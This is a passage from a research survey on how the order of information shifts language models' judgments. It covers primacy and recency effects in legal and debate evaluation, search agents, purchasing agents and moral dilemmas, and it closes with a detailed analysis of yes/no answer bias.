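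The evidence also comes from only two models, both made by OpenAI. In the newer one, the effect was about a fifth the size of GPT-4o's with one rating and a third with two. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but the difference counts against the idea that all language models must have a strong recency effect because they attend more to nearby text. OpenAI does not publish the details of its models' designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change in architecture or in training was responsible.

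The experiment also doesn't show why the later part counted more. Bessis and colleagues point out that reversing the evidence changes both the sequence of the arguments and how far each one is from the answer, and they suggest adding filler text to separate these two factors. Under the simple penalty formula, filler between the two parts should increase the recency effect, because it increases the difference in their distances from the answer. Filler after both parts should leave the balance unchanged, because it moves both away from the answer by the same amount. If the model instead treats the later part as an update or a conclusion, the amount of filler between the parts should matter much less.

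### Opposed legal arguments

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which reversed the order of legal arguments, covers models from more companies and a more evaluative kind of question. The 15 disputes came from appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so there was no uncontroversial right answer. The researchers tested 20 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. The flip rates given earlier do not show whether the side presented last benefited.

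In seven of the 20 configurations, the results show a statistically significant lean towards one position, and five of the seven leaned towards the second party. Mistral Small 3.2 had the strongest lean, siding with the second party in 65% of trials. Both configurations of Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 59%. DeepSeek's reasoning model and a small Qwen model leaned the other way, choosing the first party in 57% and 58% of trials. The remaining 13 configurations, including those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no reliable lean. (The article's text counts eight leaning configurations, but its figures for the eighth, a Gemini model, show a nearly even split.)

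GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest flip rate, 58%, yet it chose the first party 51% of the time, so its switches in the two directions almost cancelled out. Some switches were probably also random. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11% of trials. When it decided the same disputes from the facts alone, it gave its more common answer 92% of the time. Two independent runs at that level of consistency could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases. That is more than 11%, so reversing the arguments may have had no effect on Gemini.

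These results give the recency view some support, since more configurations gave more weight to later information than gave more weight to earlier information. But most showed no reliable order effect, and the strongest effect was in a small model.

### The last word in a debate

Model judges have also favoured the side that speaks last in a debate. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the winners of 1,300 debates from a public debating website. They chose the debates so that each side closed half of them and, by audience vote, won as often when it closed as when it did not. When they labelled the sides A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the side supporting the motion in 61% of the debates that side closed and 33% of those its opponent closed. For GPT-4 the figures were 55% and 45%. Both models also favoured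 the closing side with the other labels they tested.

The bias was again weaker in the newer model, and it was separate from the effect of option order. Both models tended to prefer whichever side the final question named second, so the researchers kept that order fixed when comparing results by which side had closed the debate.

*Debatrix* (2024) found a more extreme result in British Parliamentary debates, where two teams speak in the opening half and two in the closing half. When GPT-4 judged these debates, it always chose a team from the closing half, usually the one that spoke last.

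*Debatrix* suggests that when all the teams are about equally good, the last to speak may look more convincing because it can answer the others without being answered. This explanation has little to do with memory or attention. A judge who favours the last team for this reason is responding to a real difference in what was said, so this may not be an order effect in the strict sense. *An Empirical Analysis* has a similar problem, because it compared different debates instead of presenting the same debate in two orders.

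The debates in Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, were better suited to reversing the order of the arguments. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the previous rounds. Neither had the last word, so the experimenters could swap the order on the page without changing who had replied to whom. They ran every debate in both orders to counter position bias in the model judges. The debates concerned factual questions about stories, but the same procedure would work for a policy debate.

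### Results that favour the first item

Several experiments contradict a general rule of recency. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports a primacy effect on factual beliefs. This may be compatible with the guilt ratings, because the list held no opposing evidence and a model might weigh later items more heavily only when items conflict. The effect is harder to reconcile with the attention mechanism. If nearby tokens had more influence simply because they were nearby, the evidence should have mattered most at the end of the list. The Gemma judges described earlier did see conflicting arguments, and they still strongly favoured whichever side of a factual dispute came first.

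*PRIMEAPE* (2026) found a first-position bias in models that compare two written responses. When the same pair was shown in both orders, the models chose whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, had the largest biases. The reasoning models' preference for the last option is also an option-order effect, so the two results show that even this simpler kind of effect has no fixed direction.

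Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked four models to rank the arguments in online debates by strength and compared the rankings with scores from a formal theory of argument. Agreement showed no steady trend over the course of a debate. With plain instructions, average agreement (where 1 is perfect and 0 is none) was 0.18 for arguments in the first quarter, 0.31 in the second, −0.04 in the third and 0.19 in the last. If models simply processed later arguments better, agreement should have risen towards the end. However, these figures measure how accurately the models ranked arguments at each position, and a model could rank late arguments inaccurately while still giving them too much weight.

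When models debate each other, speaking first can be an advantage. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weaker ones spoke in turn, and the group then chose an answer by majority. The strong model's influence on the answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last. The questions had correct answers, and the group was also more accurate when the strong model spoke first. The first speaker can shape what the others say, which is impossible when a judge reads a finished transcript. Changing the speaking order therefore also changes the arguments, so the result does not show how a single agent would weigh two fixed memos.

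*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) examines political attitudes, which are closer to value judgments. Three model agents, playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant, debated abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six speaking orders. In the early rounds, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning attitudes when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were usually about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened the debate.

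## The view that the first information counts most

The opposite view is that what a model reads first influences its judgment most. One argument is that the architecture of language models feeds early text into the processing of everything after it. Another, which applies only to agents, is that what an agent reads first can affect what it looks for next.

### Why early text might weigh more

In language models, a rule called the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as a one-way network that favours the start of the text. Information from the first token can reach every other token, and that reach shrinks with each later position, down to none for the last token.

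The advantage builds up over a model's layers. In the first layer, tokens draw on each other's raw content. From the second layer on, they draw on versions that already contain earlier material. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. The third token's content then comes from these sources:

| | From the first token | From the second token | From the third token |
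|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The first token's share grows because later tokens receive its information both directly and through the second token, which has already absorbed some of it. Wu and colleagues proved that in a simplified network made only of attention layers, this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this growth but does not stop it.

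The distance penalty behind the recency view pulls the other way. To combine the two, Wu and colleagues in effect count the routes by which a token's content can travel through the layers to the answer:

influence is proportional to (number of routes) × e^(−m × distance)

A token further from the answer has more tokens in between, so it has more routes to the answer. For example, the middle words of the two landlord memos are 300 and 100 tokens before the answer. If m is again 0.005 and both words are equally relevant, the later word has 2.7 times as much influence in a single layer, where each word has one route. With two layers, the earlier word has 301 routes and the later one has 101, so the earlier word has slightly more influence. With three layers, it has a little over three times as much. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures illustrate the direction of the change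 rather than its exact size.

In real models, the opening words do not drown out everything else, although this calculation alone predicts that they would, because real models often have dozens of layers. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way each layer adds its result to what a token already holds instead of replacing it. When the mathematics includes this, the first token no longer inevitably takes over, and the outcome depends on how much mixing the layers do in total. At realistic depths, the competing forces often produce a U-shaped curve, in which both ends of the text have more influence than the middle.

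Wu and colleagues also tested their theory on small networks, which had to find a matching item in a list of eight. The match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, so the training data did not favour any position. Deeper networks still favoured earlier positions more strongly than shallower ones, with every position encoding the researchers tried. This is good evidence that the architecture alone can produce a primacy effect, at least in networks much simpler than a chatbot.

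*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a related phenomenon, the attention sink, in which the first few tokens of a text receive disproportionately high attention regardless of their meaning. Wu and colleagues trace this to the same one-way structure. Attention sinks are weak evidence for primacy in judgment, though, because the first few tokens in an agent's context usually belong to the system prompt. A sink there would not favour either landlord memo.

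The U-shaped curve became well known through a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and others, whose title begins "Lost in the Middle" (as does the title of the 2025 study of noun lists). It reported that models retrieved information less accurately from the middle of a long prompt than from either end. Later work suggests that the curve may not be general. In Wu and colleagues' networks, it appeared only when the training data put the answers at the beginning and the end. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) repeated one token at several points in a prompt, measured which repetition most influenced the model's next word, and found that the favoured positions differed between models. The 2023 curve also describes retrieval, so it has little bearing on two short memos that a model can retrieve equally well.

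### How the first result steers an agent's search

When a model receives all the material at once, order can only change how it weighs that material, but an agent chooses some of what it reads, so order can also change what it reads next. Suppose the agent working on the landlord question searches the web, and the top result describes an owner who received threats after a city published his name. The agent may look next for other cases of harassment and never read the tenants' side. The first document would then affect the recommendation even if the agent weighed everything it read evenly.

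Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how the order of search results affects agents running on ten models. They generated small fictional worlds with known answers, so the models could not rely on facts from their training. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three short documents in that world named the right person, Ines Ashdown, two named the wrong one, Maren Morrow, and fifteen were irrelevant.

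The agent had three tool calls, and could use each to search or to open a document. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document, each with a nine-word preview. The experimenters swapped only the positions of the right and wrong documents. In a comparison condition, the model had no tools and received all five relevant documents in full, with either a right or a wrong one at the top.

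The table gives the rise in wrong answers, in percentage points, when the misleading document came first:

| Model | Agent searches | All evidence supplied | Declined to choose while searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
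| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |

The researchers detected an effect in nine of the ten searching agents. The exception is Claude Fable 5, which gave so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. When the models were given all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

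GLM-5's small figure is misleading because most of its replies described the sources as conflicting and gave no answer, and the researchers did not count these replies as wrong. When the misleading document came first, the model gave an answer in only about 9% of trials, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

The idea that the first result steers the search fits Claude Opus 5 better than it fits some of the other models. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it did in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a correct document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those. MiniMax M2.5 followed a similar pattern. Since Sol and MiniMax usually opened a correct document, the order of the results seems to have affected how they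 settled the conflict more than which documents they found. These comparisons are only descriptive, because the models chose what to open.

Results differed sharply between searching and reading everything at once, but the two conditions also differed in other ways. Models that read everything at once had full documents instead of previews and did not have to ration their tool calls. They also had three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one, whereas the first page of search results showed one of each. A model that only counted documents would get the right answer when reading everything at once but find a tie on the first page of search results. The experimenters also shuffled the remaining documents separately for each order in the read-everything condition, so the orders differed in more than which document came first.

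Order may therefore matter most when the evidence is otherwise balanced, whether or not the model is searching. Xiao and Yu cite a related 2025 finding by Florin Cuconasu and others that the strength of position effects depends on the mix of relevant and distracting passages.

These questions were all factual, and each was designed to have one correct answer. The landlord question has no predetermined answer, and an agent may find the considerations on each side about equally strong. If it then favours whichever side its search returned first, order could affect value judgments just as much, but Xiao and Yu did not test this.

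### Early suggestions and dead ends

Xiao and Yu's other experiments show more directly how early material can steer a search. In one, the user asked who wrote a fictional work, suggested a wrong name, and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion. With the suggestion, the share of trials in which its search results contained evidence for the right answer fell from 76% to 21%, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. Some of this effect is due to the search tool, which matched keywords and so returned more documents about whichever name the agent typed.

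The wrong guess had no detectable effect on the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. It reduced the accuracy of Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax by 15 to 22 points, although evidence for the right answer appeared in their results about as often as without the guess. An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised Luna's accuracy by 30 points and Sol's by 40. The same instruction lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 10.5 points even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing evidence, so finding such evidence evidently does not make every model more accurate.

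In another experiment, the agent received a record of ten search steps that had led nowhere. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches and 100% with no record. The effect was much smaller in seven other models and absent in MiniMax. Describing the failed work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so there is no sign that the models were defending their own earlier choices.

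Both experiments show that an agent's starting point can change which evidence it goes on to read. Measuring this effect requires letting the agent run its own searches, because a fixed set of documents removes the agent's choice of what to read. Neither experiment measures an order effect in the strict sense, because each adds material instead of reordering it.

### Speaking first in a debate

Models that debate each other also create some of the material they then judge. *When Order Matters* reports debates between one strong and two weaker models, in which only the first speaker answered before seeing another answer. On questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when answering alone, the strong model's answer prevailed 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

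Deference to earlier speakers seems to explain some of this. When the researchers told the strong model to be less agreeable, it prevailed 68% of the time despite speaking last, recovering almost half of what it had lost by not speaking first.

*When Order Matters* also cites a 2026 experiment by Zhang and others that found the opposite. The models wrote their views independently, and the researchers varied only the order of those views in the text that the debaters read next. Later views had more influence. The two findings are compatible if speaking first helps by shaping what the other models write, while coming last helps when the texts are already fixed. If so, an agent could show primacy in a live discussion and recency when it reads the minutes.

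The three-way political debates in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* are closer to value judgments than those debates, which concerned questions with correct answers. They covered a ban on one method of abortion, stricter gun laws, a factory that would create jobs but damage the climate, and whether immigrants take jobs from American-born workers. On the first three topics, the agents expressed views closer to those of the first speaker's party in the early rounds, but this tendency had mostly faded by the closing remarks.

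This is probably the most relevant evidence for primacy in value judgments, but it is fairly limited. The debaters were instances of Llama 3.2 with assigned political identities, so a change in their statements may reflect how they played those roles rather than what the model would recommend. Another small model, Mistral 7B, scored each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a set position on the topic. The researchers report that speaking order had a statistically significant effect in the debates on abortion, guns and the climate, but they do not report the size of the effect, so it may have been small.

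The closing statement, rather than the ten rounds of argument, may have made the effect fade. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced the closing statement with an ordinary round of debate and found that announcing the close made the Republican agent, in particular, move away from its mid-debate position and towards the Democrat's. They suggest that an agent under pressure to commit falls back on attitudes from its training. If the closing statement pulls every debate towards the same default, it would also hide any differences caused by speaking order. Even if the effect fades through argument, an agent that had to act after the opening round would act on attitudes that the first speaker had already shifted.

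### Trait lists and conflicting documents

Asch's trait lists are the classic demonstration of primacy in people. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) tried a version of them on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He created 200 pairs of job candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same six adjectives, three favourable and three unfavourable, but one description began with the favourable ones and the other with the unfavourable ones.

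When the models were asked to choose which candidate to interview, GPT-4o picked the one whose description opened favourably in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini split evenly. Claude declined every time, on the grounds that the two candidates had the same characteristics.

Hämäläinen then had the models rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both candidates in a pair the same rating. Where the ratings differed, all three models more often favoured the candidate whose good qualities came last, which is a recency effect. Gemini rated that candidate higher in 59% of pairs and the other candidate higher in 1.5%.

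The separate ratings are closer to Asch's main experiment, in which each group of people heard the adjectives in only one order. In these ratings, the models showed recency, the opposite of the human effect. GPT-4o showed primacy when it compared two candidates but recency when it rated them one at a time. Deciding whether to interview someone is an evaluation rather than a moral judgment, and all three models are now old, but the result counts against the idea that models have simply absorbed primacy from human writing.

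The 2026 conference paper *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* also found that many models do not follow the human pattern. Whether people give more weight to the first or the latest information can depend on when they update their beliefs.

Google's Gemma models provide some of the clearest evidence for primacy. The Gemma judges described earlier strongly favoured whichever side of a factual dispute came first. Fitch tested ten versions of an experiment in which two documents made conflicting recommendations, keeping the disagreement the same in each. She found a preference for the first document in all ten, although its size varied fivefold with the wording. If the model would otherwise be evenly split between two words, her figures imply that recommending a word in the first document raises its chance of being chosen to 54% in the version with the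 weakest effect and 71% in the one with the strongest.

The preference was stronger when the two documents used identical sentences apart from the recommended word. When Fitch labeled one document an official guideline and the other a team update, the labels had about four times as much influence as the order. Her test used one small model and 13 pairs of project-management terms, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. Still, an agent's files and notes usually differ in wording and give some indication of their source, so order should matter less for them than for two near-identical paragraphs.

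### First offers and first options

Agents prefer what comes first most strongly when they make purchases. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents bought meals or building work for customers, and others sold them for businesses. A buying agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. Its instructions were to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

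The buying agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least, but in the market for building work it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business's place in the search results mattered much less. When three businesses were identical, the stronger models chose each about equally often, regardless of its place in the list.

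Bansal and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the first offer, but they also observe that some agents paid without waiting for another one. Later offers could not influence those choices, so the result may have more to do with when agents stop looking than with how they weigh what they have read.

Stopping early can leave customers worse off. When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that an agent with more results contacts more unsuitable businesses, which makes a poor early offer more likely. An agent that chose policies in the same way would adopt the first acceptable proposal without checking whether a later one was fairer.

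*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (February 2026) found that medical agents also favoured the first of two sources. The agents chose between two tools that supplied clinical guidelines, one genuine and one fake. They were right 82% of the time when the genuine guideline came first and 37% when the fake one did. Researchers have known about this kind of option-order effect since at least 2023, when *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* found that ChatGPT tended to choose labels that appeared early in a list.

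Even in simple choices, however, models do not always favour the first option. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, had models compare job applicants' résumés and, in a separate test, paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to pick the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured the first of two colours in the two best quality groups and the second in the two worst. If the pattern carried over, models would lean towards the later option in the many moral dilemmas that offer only bad options, and towards the earlier one when choosing between two attractive policies, but Yin and colleagues tested only résumés and colours.

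## The view that order changes the answer and not the underlying values

A model that changes its answer to a moral question when someone swaps the options may have weighed the question differently, or it may just tend to pick the second line, the letter B or the word "no". According to the third view, such habits explain many apparent shifts in models' moral judgments. The model has a fairly stable position, but the way the question presents the answers can make it report a different one.

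### Preferences that came from the test

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an experiment in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models the Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars. Each scenario describes a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", that differ in who dies. Takemoto used each model's choices to estimate how strongly it preferred to save, for example, young people over old people or humans over pets.

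Oh and Demberg first repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, with 50,000 scenarios, and got almost the same results as Takemoto. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. The model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its estimated preferences reversed.

A model that always picks (B) should not appear to have any preferences, but this one did because Takemoto's program distributed the outcomes unevenly between the two cases. The outcome that saved the larger group was Case 1 in 6,256 scenarios and Case 2 in 2,086. A model that ignored the number of lives would therefore save the larger group 75% of the time if it always picked the first case and 25% of the time if it always picked the second.

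Many of these preferences disappeared when Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of scenarios and showed little preference on many of the nine dimensions. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had more consistent preferences, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

The researchers also measured how many answers changed, compared with the original prompt, after edits that left the dilemmas themselves alone:

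| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes swapped, labels left in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" replaced by "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Double bars added between sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

A model that answered at random would change about half its answers after a swap. Mistral changed 78%, so it must often have chosen the same label or position regardless of which outcome was there. Llama 3.1 70B changed 19%, and option order probably explains only part of that, since adding some punctuation changed 11%. The settings also allowed some random variation between runs.

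These results show that the test distorted the models' apparent values, but they don't show that the models had stable values. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason reliably about this kind of dilemma. The same models were accurate across different wordings when a scenario involved no conflict between values, so the instability seems to come from the difficulty of the dilemmas rather than a general failure to understand the question.

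### Lines and letters

Swapping two options usually changes both the line and the letter on which each one appears. In 2024, Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, used three kinds of swap to tell the two apart. Suppose a question offers "A. Publish the landlords' names" and, below it, "B. Keep them private". An experimenter can exchange the texts, exchange the letters, or exchange the whole lines. The results depend on what guides the model's choice:

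| What the model does | Texts exchanged | Letters exchanged | Whole lines exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first line | Policy changes | Same policy | Policy changes |
| Always picks the letter B | Policy changes | Policy changes | Same policy |
| Prefers one policy | Same policy | Same policy | Same policy |

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,367 moral scenarios. Llama 2 13B tended to choose B in the scenarios with no clearly right answer. As a result, its consistency on those scenarios differed by almost 80 percentage points depending on whether the researchers swapped the answers' letters or their whole lines. A tester who used only one of these swaps could have judged the model very consistent or very inconsistent, depending on which one they chose.

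When GPT-3.5 had to repeat its preferred option instead of naming a letter, its average consistency rose from 54% to 72% in the ambiguous scenarios and from 78% to 97% in the clear ones. Across all twelve models, average consistency was 60.7% in ambiguous scenarios and 84.8% in clear ones, so presentation affected answers more when the moral reasons on each side were closer.

Option order can also matter less than the form of the question. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas between values such as truth and loyalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in both option orders in 96.1% of dilemmas. The researchers also asked whether the first action was better than the second, again in both orders. All four answers agreed in 82.7% of dilemmas. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 94.8% and 68.7%. Some of the drop is inevitable, because four answers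 are less likely to match than two. But a model that chooses the same action in both orders could still give a different verdict when asked to compare the actions.

### A tendency to say "no"

Yes/no questions raise the same problem, even though they have no list of actions to shuffle. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

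One of their tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers asked whether the writer was in the wrong for doing something and whether the writer would be in the wrong for not doing it. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

The models also favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. This is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no", because answering "no" to "Should I do it?" also recommends doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues distinguished the two by changing the wording so that "no" sometimes meant acting.

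Many experiments do not include this check. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) asked two OpenAI models for advice on the trolley problem, 1,000 times per model and case. GPT-4o said "yes" to diverting the trolley in 41.5% of replies, and o1-mini in 99.2%. For pushing a man, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. In both cases, "yes" meant sacrificing one person to save five. o1-mini may have been more willing to make the sacrifice, or the difference may be partly due to a greater tendency to say "yes". Repeating the question makes the percentages more precise but does not distinguish these explanations.

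Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a related effect of answer format. Models judged value statements more negatively when they had to choose between two answers than when they could use a continuous scale.

### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

A model's tendency to answer "no" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" has at least three possible causes: the negative verdict, the word "no" itself, and its position as the last option. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, designed an experiment to measure the effect of each separately.

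Huang used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues, on subjects such as assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant. The main results cover 18 because several models refused to answer two about a vet. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much reasoning a model can do before it answers, and ran 1.35 million trials, each in a fresh session.

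The first step is to reverse the question. Some trials ask "Do you approve?" and others "Do you oppose?", with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Let p₊ be the share of trials in which the model supports the action when support means answering "yes". Let p₋ be the share in which it supports the action when support means answering "no". Then:

Stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

Bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. A positive stance favours the action. A positive bias pulls the answer towards "yes", and a negative bias pulls it towards "no".

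Suppose an agent says "yes" in 90% of trials when asked whether it approves of publishing landlords' names, and "no" in 50% when asked whether it opposes publishing them. Then p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.5, so the stance is 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4 and the bias is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Someone who asked only the first question would think the agent strongly favoured publication, while someone who asked only the second would think it had no preference. A stance of 0.4 corresponds to 70% support, the average of 90% and 50%.

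The second step is to reverse the printed order of the answers, so that "yes or no" becomes "no or yes". A bias towards the word "no" stays the same, but a bias towards the last option now favours "yes". Averaging the biases measured in the two orders gives the effect of the word, and half the difference between them gives the effect of position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91 in the usual order, meaning it answered "no" about 95% of the time across the two questions. A model that treated "approve" and "oppose" as opposites would say "no" half the time. The word "no" accounts for −0.70 of the bias and its position for −0.21. With "no" printed first, the position effect favors "yes" instead, so the bias shrinks to −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49, and the model would say "no" about 75% of the time.

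The figures for this configuration are less certain than most because they are based on 43% of the planned sets of matched questions. Huang left out any set in which the software could not read one of the answers.

The table gives the results for nine of the configurations. Reasoning was off for the Claude and GPT models and on for the two Gemini models. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

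| Model | Bias in the usual order | Word | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 |
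| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

The sizable position effects are all in Claude models and favour the last option. Both Gemini models leaned towards the first option, but the effects were too small to remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Huang made.

### Replacing the words with labels

In the first two steps, the word "no" always goes with the negative verdict, so the two cannot be distinguished. Huang therefore replaced the words with arbitrary labels. "A" meant yes and "B" meant no in some trials, and the reverse in others. Huang also varied the printed order.

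Sonnet 4.5 had a strong pull towards "no", but when letters stood for the verdicts, the measured effect for the negative verdict was +0.04. The model favoured one letter over the other, whichever verdict that letter stood for. This suggests that the pull towards "no" came more from the word than from the idea of rejecting the action.

Changing the labels could also reverse the position effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the last option when the labels were "yes" and "no" (−0.13). It favoured the first option when the labels were plus and minus signs (+0.13) or the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.21), and showed almost no position effect with the letters A and B (+0.01). Sonnet 5 showed almost no position effect in the yes/no test but clearly favoured the last option with letters (−0.22). A primacy or recency effect in option order may therefore hold only for a particular set of labels, even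 for one model and one set of dilemmas.

GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias that the yes/no test did not detect. With letters, it gave the "yes" verdict about 71% of the time, often agreeing both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. The first version of Huang's paper, from July 2026, covered fewer models and concluded that no leading model was biased toward a verdict itself. The revised version reports Luna as the largest exception, although its bias also depended on how Huang reversed the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", the effect with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two Claude models that Huang retested with the rewritten question said "no" even more often than before.

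Answering "no" to both questions could sometimes be reasonable, since a person who is undecided about publishing the names might neither approve of it nor oppose it. Huang acknowledges that forced answers cannot fully rule out indecision as the explanation, but gives reasons to doubt it. The models nearly always took a side when they could answer in their own words, and the pull towards "no" mostly vanished when letters replaced the words. GPT-5.4 mini was also close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet it had almost no pull towards either word.

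### Why close decisions are more vulnerable

Huang's results also help to explain why ambiguous dilemmas produce more inconsistency. A model with a strong view gives the same answer despite a small push, while one that is nearly undecided may not. Huang describes this with a formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the model's stance as measured by ratings, m is how strongly the wording or position pushes the answer, and s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5.

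With a push of 0.2 and an s of 0.3, a model that is exactly undecided (θ = 0) supports the action 66% of the time when the push favours support and 34% when the push is against it, a gap of 32 percentage points. If the model strongly supports the action (θ = 0.9), the same push changes far fewer answers. The figures are then 98% and 91%, a gap of about 6 points.

A low average bias can therefore mean that a model resists order effects or that the test contained few dilemmas on which it was close to undecided. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias, which is fairly good evidence of resistance. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its low average is weak evidence of how it would respond to a dilemma on which it had no firm view.

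Huang also used the formula to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas. It predicted an average word effect of −0.44 and a position effect of −0.37, and the measured effects were −0.49 and −0.32. But its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and for position, assuming the old average would have worked better. The formula is more useful for explaining the general pattern than for correcting a particular answer.

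### Is there a stable position underneath?

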